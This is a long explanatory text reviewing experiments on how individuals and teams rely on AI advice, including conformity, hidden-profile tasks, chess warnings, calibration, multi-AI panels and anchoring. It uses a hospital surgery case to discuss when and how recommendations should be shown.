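People follow others for at least two reasons. They may treat another person's opinion as evidence, which psychologists call informational influence. For example, a surgeon may change her mind because a colleague has seen many similar patients. People may also want to fit in or avoid disapproval, which is called normative influence, as when a junior doctor keeps quiet to avoid annoying the surgeon.

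Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to separate the two. They asked 60 Americans online to imagine they were assistant physicians deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, another bowel disease. Participants saw one symptom and one to three earlier diagnoses from human clinicians, AI clinicians or both. Each symptom and each diagnosis had a two-in-three chance of being right, and each clinician had independent information about the patient.

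Under these rules, each piece of evidence doubles the odds of the disease it points to. If appendicitis has one more piece in its favour than diverticulitis, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. A lead of two pieces makes it 4 to 1 (80%), and a lead of three makes it 8 to 1 (89%). It shouldn't matter whether a piece comes from the symptom, a person or an AI. The researchers compared this ideal with how confident participants were, and estimated how heavily people weighed each source:

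log₂(odds of appendicitis) = 1.41·*s* + 1.00·*h* + 0.87·*m*

Here *s* is 1 if the symptom points to appendicitis and −1 if it points to diverticulitis. *h* is the number of human clinicians who chose appendicitis minus the number who chose diverticulitis, and *m* is the same difference for AI clinicians. The formula leaves out a slight general preference for appendicitis. An ideal reasoner would give all three a weight of 1. Participants gave human advice the right weight on average, AI advice slightly too little, and their own symptom far too much.

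Suppose a participant's symptom suggests appendicitis and a single adviser disagrees. The evidence is evenly balanced, so the participant should be 50% sure. By the formula, the participant would still be about 59% sure of appendicitis if the adviser were an AI, and about 57% sure if the adviser were human. People do give human advice slightly more weight than AI advice, but this matters much less than the extra weight they give to what they have seen themselves.

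Participants responded to stronger evidence in much the same way whether it came from people or AIs, so Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight on human advice to normative influence. However, the experiment was so small that it could rule out only a large difference in how participants responded to the evidence. When advisers supported the participant's own symptom, participants followed it 84% of the time with human advisers and 78% with AI advisers.

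The label is open to question because each participant sat alone with a screen, with nobody to please or annoy. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may not have believed the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed. The result is better evidence of a mild preference for human advice than of a wish to fit in. That preference disappeared in a second experiment, in which the advisers differed in accuracy and participants had to weigh accuracy against the size of the majority. In that experiment, people gave advice less weight than it deserved.

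The experiment's advisers also had independent information, which real teams often lack. If the hospital followed the same rules, the tablet would be one piece of evidence for waiting, and the opinions of the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the AI would be three for operating. With a lead of two, operating would have an 80% chance of being right. But if the three opinions rest on the same record and so amount to one piece of evidence, the chance is only 50%. A junior doctor who counts the three opinions as separate evidence could give way much too easily, even if she weighs each one perfectly and doesn't care about fitting in.

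### Rejecting wrong advice and still choosing wrongly

Zercher and colleagues tested whether teams that resist a wrong recommendation also find the right answer. They used a hidden-profile task in which 215 students in 81 teams acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the 16 facts that everyone knew made Gamma look worst, and the other 24 were spread across three information sheets. Each student had ten minutes to memorise one sheet and then privately marked a favourite. The teams discussed the choice face to face for up to 30 minutes, and each student earned a bonus if their team chose Gamma.

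Some teams had three students and no AI. Others had three students and "Alex", a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the remaining teams, two students had a sheet each and Alex had only the third, which led it to recommend one of the worse candidates. The researchers told the students that Alex had relevant information but didn't say how much.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with some of the facts |
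|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 teams of three | 28 teams of three | 28 teams of two |
| AI's recommendation | None | Right | Wrong |
| Acceptance | – | 79% | 41% |
| Chose the best candidate | 28.0% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Scattered facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

(The acceptance figures and the counts of facts cover slightly fewer teams than the first row.)

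Teams without an AI did hardly better than the 25% expected from random guessing. The fully informed AI helped a great deal, but nearly a third of the teams that had it still missed the correct answer, Gamma, even though the AI on their laptop could have given them that answer and every fact behind it.

The students followed right advice about twice as often as wrong advice, but rejecting wrong advice often didn't lead them to the right candidate. About 59% of the teams with the partly informed AI rejected its recommendation, but only 28.6% chose Gamma, the right candidate. By a rough calculation, around half of the teams that rejected the recommended candidate chose a different wrong one.

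They did so because they fell back on their first preferences. In 86% of these teams, the final choice was a candidate whom at least one member had favoured before the discussion. All eight teams that chose Gamma included someone who had favoured Gamma from the start, so none of these teams discovered the best candidate by talking. The teams without an AI behaved much the same way, and six of the seven that succeeded had a member who favoured Gamma at the start. When the AI had all the facts, a team's success didn't depend on its members' first preferences.

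The failure is odd because the teams could have identified Gamma by ignoring the partly informed AI's bad recommendation and combining the facts on its sheet with those on the two students' sheets. They talked more about the facts that only Alex had than about the facts on the students' own sheets, and they questioned its answers more often than teams with the fully informed AI did. Yet getting its facts did not measurably help them. Of the teams that obtained everything Alex had, only 23% chose Gamma when Alex had one sheet, compared with 82% when Alex had all three.

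Zercher and colleagues attribute this to social validation. When Alex had all the facts, each one also appeared on a student's sheet, so someone could confirm it, but when Alex had its own sheet, nobody could confirm the facts that appeared only there. In the videos, teams often seemed more surprised by these facts than by new facts from a fellow student, and they examined Alex's more closely. Doubts about the facts and the advice may then have reinforced each other, so that the students kept their initial preferences. Doctors who learned that the AI had no data on the tablet might make the same mistake and also disregard its measurement of the swelling, which could still be correct.

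The teams with the partly informed AI had only two humans, so the comparison of 28.6% with 28.0% is between two students with an AI and three students without one. The AI may have added nothing, or it may have replaced a third student without making the result worse. The smaller teams also had one fewer person who might favour Gamma or challenge the others. The researchers adjusted some of their measures of discussion for team size, but they could not account for what a third student would have said.

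The version of Alex that had more facts also gave better advice. Testing an AI that had only some of the facts but recommended Gamma would help to show which difference mattered more. The explanation based on trust is also tentative, because the students rated their trust only after the discussion. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the students could consult it only by typing. They mostly saw it as a tool, although the researchers had introduced it as part of the team.

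### When an AI agrees with the team's mistake

First preferences also held back people who were much better at their task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) followed 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, through two tournaments. For one type of question, each team talked and gave a joint answer. The players then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and could keep or change their own answer. The 16 AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and were between 30% and 80% accurate.

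Players and AIs together did better than either alone. Most of the teams' remaining mistakes about the AI came from relying on it too little. By the researchers' count, in 3.9% of opportunities teams kept a wrong answer when an AI had offered the right one, and in 1.7% they gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one.

These figures are far below the 68% over-reliance in the COMPAS experiment, partly because the two studies counted different things. Gor and colleagues recorded each team's first answer and could see whether the AI had changed it. Chiang and colleagues had no first answer, so their figure includes errors that people would have made anyway. The quiz players may well have been more discerning, but the gap between 68% and 1.7% greatly exaggerates the difference.

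Under-reliance, the failure to adopt a right answer from an AI, rose to 64.5% when the team was wrong and one of its two AIs gave the same wrong answer while the other was right. Strong teams were especially prone to this. Gor and colleagues call it confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and that may be right. But it is often reasonable to prefer an answer backed by the players and one AI to an answer backed by one AI alone, and the 64.5% covers only cases in which the shared answer was wrong. To tell bias from bad luck, one would also need to know how often the players were right when an AI agreed with them.

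When players and AIs disagreed, going by the AIs' confidence scores was little better than guessing. Still, the teams' error rate on these questions fell with practice, from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Through discussion, the teams also found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the AIs had started with it.

On another type of question, the AIs could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer lost the team points or the chance to reply. The players could "mute" an AI to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, though 73% of their decisions to mute came later than they should have. A muted AI still offered suggestions when the team conferred, so the players could use its suggestions even if they distrusted its judgement about when to answer. The students with the partly informed Alex failed to do something similar.

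### Why the findings conflict

Some of the conflict comes from differences in what a team can check during the meeting. Nobody in a chatroom can check whether a defendant will reoffend, so a member who doubts the AI can offer only an opinion. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, which may be why the students who solved puzzles together seemed to need the chatbot less. Quiz questions fall in between, because a player may recognise the right answer but be unable to prove it.

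Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) found in *When in Doubt!* that harder tasks made people disagree with an AI more, although Chiang and colleagues suspect that people relied on COMPAS partly because the task was hard. At Delft University of Technology, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju asked 256 people to plan trips in pairs by choosing the best of ten routes. Each pair had either four or eight constraints to consider, such as fares and travel times. Some pairs had exact figures, while others had ranges or probabilities for things like traffic and weather. Each pair made a choice, saw the advice of an imperfect AI and chose again.

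More constraints and more uncertainty made the pairs less accurate and less likely to agree with the AI. The advice still improved their choices in every condition, most when there were many constraints. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju attribute the improvement to pairs combining the advice with their own judgement, because the pairs that gained most did not simply agree with the AI more.

Uncertainty also made pairs talk for longer after seeing the advice. Pairs facing more constraints worked more efficiently, although the researchers had expected extra constraints to slow them down too. This is possibly because people with exact figures can check a suggested route against each constraint, even if they would never have found the route themselves. When the figures are only probabilities, a pair can keep arguing without reaching agreement. If so, a team may use advice well on a complicated problem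 and badly on a simple but uncertain one.

The AI's accuracy also matters, as does what people know about it. COMPAS and the participants had both scored around 63% in practice, so the participants had little reason to defer to it or ignore it. The quiz players had several rounds to learn which AIs were good. The students choosing a pilot had no record of Alex's accuracy and didn't know which facts Alex had. But a good record doesn't guarantee deference, since the puzzle-solving teams seemed to rely less on a chatbot that had just given nine right answers in a row.

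The groups using COMPAS also saw its recommendation before they had formed a view, whereas the quiz players, the puzzle solvers and the Delft pairs all answered first and so had something to defend. None of these experiments varied the task, the AI's accuracy and the order of events together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

In the hospital, who else agrees may matter most, because the AI would be confirming what the two senior doctors already think. One of the AIs did the same when quiz teams clung to a wrong answer. The junior doctor can't prove that waiting is better, but her colleagues can phone the daughter to confirm what she heard. They would still have to decide how much of the AI's reasoning holds once they know about the tablet.

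## What the recommendation should contain

Once the three doctors know about the tablet, the single word "operate" doesn't help them much, because it gives no sign of which parts of the AI's case still hold. A fuller recommendation might, but it takes longer to read, and it can make weak advice look well founded. In the hospital case, the advice could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the screen might show |
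|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Operate tonight. |
| Warning without a verdict | This patient may be getting worse. Review her now. |
| Verdict with reasons | Operate tonight, because the bowel is badly swollen and may be losing its blood supply. |
| Evidence for and against each option | Operating: the swelling favours it, her age counts against it. Waiting: her steady blood pressure favours it, the risk of a tear counts against it. |
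| Verdict with a stated confidence | Operate tonight. This advice was right for about 80 of 100 similar patients. |
| Several opinions | Two AIs recommend operating and one recommends waiting. |

Most experiments on these forms tested people who were deciding alone.

### Telling people what to do, or only where to look

In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe their chess experiment comparing verdicts with warnings. They chose chess because AI advice on it is extremely accurate and move quality is easy to measure. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them that such a moment was important but suggested no move. In the rest, players had no help.

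Showing players the best move and giving them a warning both led to better play than no help. Seeing the best move helped somewhat more at the moment of the signal. But after the AI had shown them a move, players made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer over them, whereas after a warning they played the following moves better.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to players thinking less when the AI supplies the answer. One participant admitted to becoming "lazy". Another cause may be that a very strong move can lead to a position the player would never have reached alone and doesn't know how to handle.

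Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, designed chess advice to deal with this problem. A chess engine chooses the move that would be best if every later move were just as good. Narayanan and colleagues instead looked for the move with the best expected result for someone who would go on playing at their usual level. To estimate this, they trained a model on 256 million positions from online games between players of widely different strengths. In a test with 20 players and 600 games, the advice improved the results of weak and middling players and worked as well as a top engine's advice for strong ones.

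The same problem could arise in the hospital. Suppose one operation would succeed 95% of the time with flawless care afterwards but only 75% with tonight's staff. A simpler operation would succeed 90% of the time with flawless care and 85% with tonight's staff. An AI that assumed flawless care would recommend the first operation, but tonight's patients would do better with the simpler one.

Warnings also help expert players more than less experienced ones. A warning alone gave experts over 70% of the benefit of being shown the best move. Poulidis and colleagues add that a warning is useful only if people have time to think. A pilot about to hit another aircraft doesn't have that time and needs an instruction instead.

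In the hospital, a warning would let the junior doctor mention the tablet without contradicting the AI. It would also leave the surgeon's opinion as the first anyone hears. The chess players had no colleagues to influence them, so the experiment can't show which of these effects would matter more. A warning's usefulness also depends on how well the AI chooses when to give it, and the AI in the experiment was almost never wrong.

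### How a prediction can crowd out other facts

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment similar to the hospital case. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. Without the prediction, the history moved their assessments closer to a fully informed benchmark, especially in the cases where it was most valuable. When the prediction appeared beside the history, their assessments instead moved away from the benchmark in those same cases.

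Radiologists can reasonably pay a little less attention to the history when an AI makes the image more informative. Suppose the image and the history are equally informative and so deserve equal weight. If the AI makes the image 1.5 times as informative, the history's share of the weight should fall from 50% to 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. But the value that radiologists got from the history fell by about 2.6 times as much as this reasoning would justify. In the example, a drop of that size would reduce the history's share from 50% to 24%.

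The radiologists stayed active, but they engaged less with the history and kept closer to the AI's prediction, so reduced effort alone does not explain the loss. It appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled.

Doctors can also give an AI too little weight. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists responded too weakly to an AI's readings, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Both findings can be true, since a doctor may trust the AI's number too little and still read the history less carefully because the number is there.

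The tablet is the kind of fact that a clinical history contains. If the surgeon and the anaesthetist respond as those radiologists did, the word "operate" will make them less curious about what the family said, even if it doesn't change their minds about surgery.

### Why reasons often fail to expose errors

An AI's reasons can help people avoid relying on it when it is wrong. If the AI recommends surgery because it has mistaken an old scar for a blockage, a surgeon who sees that reason can reject the advice. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier experiments, explanations mostly left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. Some researchers thought that merely seeing an explanation makes people trust an AI more, or anchors them to its answer.

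Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people often skip the check because it takes too much effort. In one of the earlier experiments, an AI explained its answers to reading-comprehension questions, and reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and gave a figure for each ingredient, but those figures were about as hard to judge as the total.

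On this view, people check an AI's advice when:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking exposes the error × harm avoided > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong about 10 patients in 100. If doctors take six minutes per patient to read its reasons and catch half of the errors, they spend ten hours to catch five errors, or two hours for each. If the AI instead outlines the worrying area on the scan, and doctors take one minute per patient to check the outline and catch eight of the ten errors, they spend less than 13 minutes per error caught.

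In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation followed the AI's wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance, and explanations that were easier to check reduced it further. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

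A maze suits this argument well because a route through it is hard to find but easy to check. Few medical decisions are as easy to check. The surgeon can verify that the bowel is swollen, but she has no quick way to check whether the operation can wait until morning.

Work since the maze experiments hasn't shown that explanations are a dependable remedy. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) describes the evidence on explanations as inconclusive and cites a pooled analysis in which they made no significant difference to people's performance.

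Language models can now write fluent reasons, but these don't necessarily help people spot errors either. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. GPT-4o put the AI's reasons into plain language, and before they could continue, participants had to pick out the features the AI had relied on. Participants who were right at first and then saw a single AI argue for the wrong answer gave up their right answer, on average, in 51% of cases about income, 27% of those about reoffending and 44% of those about dating. All the participants saw reasons, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without them, but reading the reasons carefully evidently wasn't enough to protect people from the AI's errors.

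The most useful reason the AI can give the hospital team may be one that a member could quickly refute if it were wrong. "This advice assumes that she takes no blood-thinning medicine" would give the junior doctor something specific to correct, unlike a well-written paragraph on the dangers of delay.

The reasons for a recommendation matter even when everyone agrees with it. Suppose the AI recommended waiting because the swelling looked mild, and the junior doctor wanted to wait until the tablet wore off. They would agree tonight but might disagree in the morning, when the tablet had worn off and the swelling still looked mild. A team that had discussed only whether to wait would not expect the disagreement.

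Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people respond when an AI's recommendation fits their values but its reasons don't, or the reverse. They measured the values of 121 adults in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire, then showed each of them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's party or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and gave reasons that fitted those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite.

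Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They chose it 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the adviser that agreed with them only on the decision, and eight points more often than the one that agreed on both. This preference was weaker when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. Participants were also more reluctant to use any adviser when it would have more control. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult and in 38% of choices about which adviser should act on their behalf.

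These dilemmas have no right answers, and Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, not which one helped them decide well. Still, the result suggests that people want more from an AI than agreement. The surgeon might welcome an argument against operating if it started from something she cared about, such as the patient's safety.

In American hospitals, giving reasons can also affect how the law treats the software. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how the agency applies the exemption. One condition is that professionals can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The maze experiments suggest this may not be enough, since people may not review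 the basis if doing so takes too long. The exemption also doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the AI in the hospital case, which processes scans, would not qualify however well it explained its recommendations.

### Evidence without a verdict

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed that an AI show the evidence for and against each hypothesis and withhold its verdict. The surgeon could ask about operating and the junior doctor about waiting, and the AI would set out what supports and what weakens each option. The doctors would then have to judge the options themselves, whereas if the AI gave a verdict, they might only ask whether to believe it.

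This could help a team that has settled on an answer too early. If the surgeon and the anaesthetist both favour operating, the screen would still show them the case against it. The tablet would then be one more risk on a list they were already discussing, so the junior doctor might find it easier to mention.

Listing the evidence for and against each option takes time. Two options make four lists, and if the doctors spend two minutes on each, the discussion takes eight minutes longer. That delay matters little when the choice is between tonight and tomorrow morning, but it is serious if the patient is bleeding. The chess results also suggest that inexperienced teams would benefit less from this format, because weaker players gained less when the AI left the answer to them.

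Withholding the verdict also reduces accuracy if the AI judges the evidence better than the team does. If the AI would choose correctly for 90 patients in 100, and the doctors using its evidence would choose correctly for 80, hiding the verdict could lead to up to ten more wrong decisions.

The lists would not be neutral either, because the AI can list only the facts it has, and the senior doctors have already read most of those in the record. Repeating them could worsen the tendency of groups to dwell on what everyone knows, and six recorded facts may look more impressive than one tablet. A designer could leave a space under each option for facts missing from the record, which would at least remind the team that the lists are incomplete.

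### What a stated confidence tells the team

An AI's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, about 90% of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so they often show high confidence in wrong answers. The invented AI in the following example has this fault.

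| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each row, which here is ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10 points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 20 points. A team that accepted the AI's confidence figures as accurate would trust it about the right amount when it was unsure and far too much when it was confident.

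Cao and colleagues trained an AI to recognise skin cancer in photographs. On 50 test images, the gap between the AI's stated confidence and its actual accuracy averaged 11 percentage points and reached 30 at its largest. They then applied a statistical correction to the AI's stated confidence, which reduced the average gap to 6 points and the largest to 14.

In the experiment, laypeople used the AI's help to judge 15 photographs, three of which showed cancer. Some saw no confidence figure, while others saw the original percentage, the corrected percentage, or the corrected figure as a frequency, such as nine out of ten similar cases. The corrected percentage was no more helpful than the original one. The frequency seemed to help people adjust how much they relied on the AI, and it made them less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first answer.

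People may find a frequency easier to interpret than an abstract chance because it describes a number of cases. But Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied more on an AI when they saw any figure for its accuracy, even 50% on a choice between two options. Some people evidently treat any number as a reason to trust the AI.

A designer might show the AI's overall accuracy instead of its confidence in each case. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 94 people recruited at German universities, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 93% of the time throughout, but the screen gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown.

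The label made no reliable difference to overall performance, but it changed which mistakes people made. When the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant still answered correctly about 73% of the time with the 95% label and about 79% of the time with the 70% label. When the AI was right, the 70% label lowered participants' accuracy by about one percentage point. Because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, this small loss roughly cancelled out the larger gain.

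Even a perfectly calibrated figure can be useless. If an AI is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every recommendation, the team can't tell which ones to doubt. A calibrated figure also averages over cases where the AI lacks relevant facts. The invented AI was right in 90 of 100 cases, so a label of 90% would be accurate overall. But it was right only 30% of the time when the record was incomplete, so a doctor who knew of a missing fact should put its chance of being right at 30%. The junior doctor is in that position tonight, and she may need to explain to her colleagues that the figure on the screen doesn't account for the tablet.

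### Several opinions side by side

A hospital that distrusts a single AI could consult several. In the first part of their study, Tsuchiya and Baba had 260 people judge 50 profiles each. Participants gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases using a series of questions, and each was right 70% of the time.

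Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks, raising average accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and median accuracy from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of AIs made no reliable difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

Extra opinions helped less than they should have in theory. If the AIs made independent errors, a majority of three would be right about 78% of the time and a majority of five about 84%. But the trees had all learned from the same data, so they probably shared some errors. Participants also didn't simply follow the majority. They responded strongly to whether the AIs agreed with one another, as the results for panels of three show.

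| | Three AIs agree | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the AIs' answer when it was right** | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |
| **Kept their own right answer when the AIs were wrong** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend drawing attention to minority views, partly because a single dissenter in a panel of five AIs made people less likely to follow the majority. On questions about reoffending, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed and 38% of the time when one dissented. A unanimous panel therefore increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

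But following the majority less often didn't always make people more accurate. When participants first disagreed with the majority about reoffending, their final answers were right 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and only 37% of the time if one AI dissented. People may also make too much of a lone dissenter. Four against one is as strong as three against none if the AIs are independent and equally accurate, since both are a lead of three. Yet on all three tasks, people switched less often when four AIs opposed one than when three agreed. (Different participants saw the two sizes of panel, so this comparison is only a rough one.)

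When a panel of five AIs split three to two, participants became less confident and no more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest arranging the AIs' reasons so people can compare them more easily. It would help the hospital team to know whether two AIs disagreed about the swelling, which the surgeon can check, or about how much risk to accept, which the doctors must decide for themselves.

Lu and colleagues studied the simpler case of one AI and one second opinion. In three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 428, 516 and 336 participants, people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. In the first experiment, they also took longer but were more confident in their correct decisions.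 Labelling the second opinion as a person's or another AI's made little difference.

The second opinion often contradicted the AI when the AI was right. By the accuracy formula, if an AI is right 80% of the time, a second opinion that lowers the share of wrong recommendations people follow by 20 percentage points adds four correct decisions per 100. That gain disappears if the share of right recommendations they follow also falls by five points.

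In the third experiment, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong recommendations than similar participants who had no second opinion, without rejecting more right ones. This happened only when the second opinion agreed with the AI fairly often. The participants who chose to ask may also have been more careful than those who didn't, so the option itself may explain only part of the difference.

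A hospital could offer doctors a second opinion on request, but the source would matter more than it did for film reviews, where every adviser judged the same text. Another AI with the same record would probably recommend operating too, but a pharmacist who phoned the daughter could find out what the patient had taken and when.

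## When the recommendation should appear

A hospital can show its doctors the same recommendation before they meet, halfway through their discussion, or after they have decided. The later it appears, the more likely it is that the doctors no longer want to change their minds.

| Moment | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has a view | Delay, and overlooking an option | Members may adopt the AI's answer and keep contrary facts to themselves |
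| After private judgements | The AI's pull on first opinions, and silence about facts that one member holds | A few minutes, and people may defend what they wrote |
| During discussion | Agreement before the team has heard the facts | Interruptions at the wrong moment |
| After a provisional team decision | The AI's influence on the discussion | The team may already feel committed |
| Only on request | Unneeded advice | A team that is confidently wrong may not ask |
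| Only when the AI disagrees | Time spent on advice that changes nothing | No warning when the team and the AI make the same mistake |

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the pull that the first figure or answer people see has on their own judgement. Researchers often measure how far advice moves people with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

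If a doctor puts the risk of waiting at 20%, sees the AI's figure of 60% and settles on 40%, she has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points towards the AI's figure, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did. That can be reasonable, since it makes sense to average two independent estimates of similar quality, and the AI generally improved the experts' performance. But wrong advice also led experts to replace correct estimates with wrong ones, at a rate of about 7%.

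For someone who decides alone, seeing a good AI's answer first may do little harm. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who saw it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

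A team has more to lose from anchoring, because each member's first judgement is also evidence for the others.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a step that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where such steps include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

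Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence figure. The rest had one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with forcing. For the whole decision, including the substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. Wrong advice still made people less accurate, even with forcing. On the questions the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without an AI, 27% with forcing, and 8% when they saw the advice at once.

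Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy either. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, a rough calculation suggests that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They trusted the forcing designs and wanted to use them slightly less, but not reliably so. There is clearer evidence of dislike in the finding that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Participants who enjoy demanding thought gained the most from forcing, but they were also the ones who clearly preferred to do without it. A hospital that judged forcing by staff satisfaction might therefore remove it where it was working.

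The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than simply waiting.

### Three private judgements in the hospital

Before the AI's recommendation appears, the three doctors could each write down a judgement on a form. The form should also ask what each doctor knows that may not be in the record, because recording preferences alone wouldn't be enough. Stasser and Titus's students recorded their preferences, and most groups whose facts were scattered among their members still chose badly.

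The surgeon might write that she would operate because the bowel is badly swollen. The anaesthetist might agree and add nothing. The junior doctor might write that she leans towards waiting, because the daughter says the patient took a blood thinner this afternoon. The software then shows all three notes together, followed by the AI's recommendation. The junior doctor has therefore reported the blood thinner before learning that both colleagues and the AI favour operating. She may still change her mind about surgery, but the information stays on the screen, as it would have if she had written "operate" in the first place.

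Waiting for the team's first judgement would not have the same effect, because it would keep the AI from influencing the team's discussion but wouldn't stop the surgeon from influencing the junior doctor. By the time the doctors reached a provisional decision, they might already have followed the surgeon's lead, and the recommendation would then confirm a decision made without the tablet.

The AI should also produce its answer before it processes the doctors' notes, because an AI that copies the doctors gives them false reassurance. In the trial with 70 clinicians, the AI often mirrored the clinician when it went second, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the AI went second,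 compared with 3% when it went first.

The hospital could instead store the AI's answer, show it after the notes, and then run the AI again with the tablet added and the doctors' opinions left out. If the recommendation changed from operating to waiting, the team would learn how much depended on that one fact.

### Advice on request, or only on disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of holding back an AI's advice in three preregistered experiments. Participants in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

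In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of the photographs and had to ask for it by pressing a key for the other half. They asked 26.5% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed advice more when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but benefited less from its help.

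The second experiment, with 77 people, always showed the AI's verdict and let participants request a score for how similar the faces were. They seem to have requested it mostly when they doubted the verdict, and having that option didn't improve their overall accuracy.

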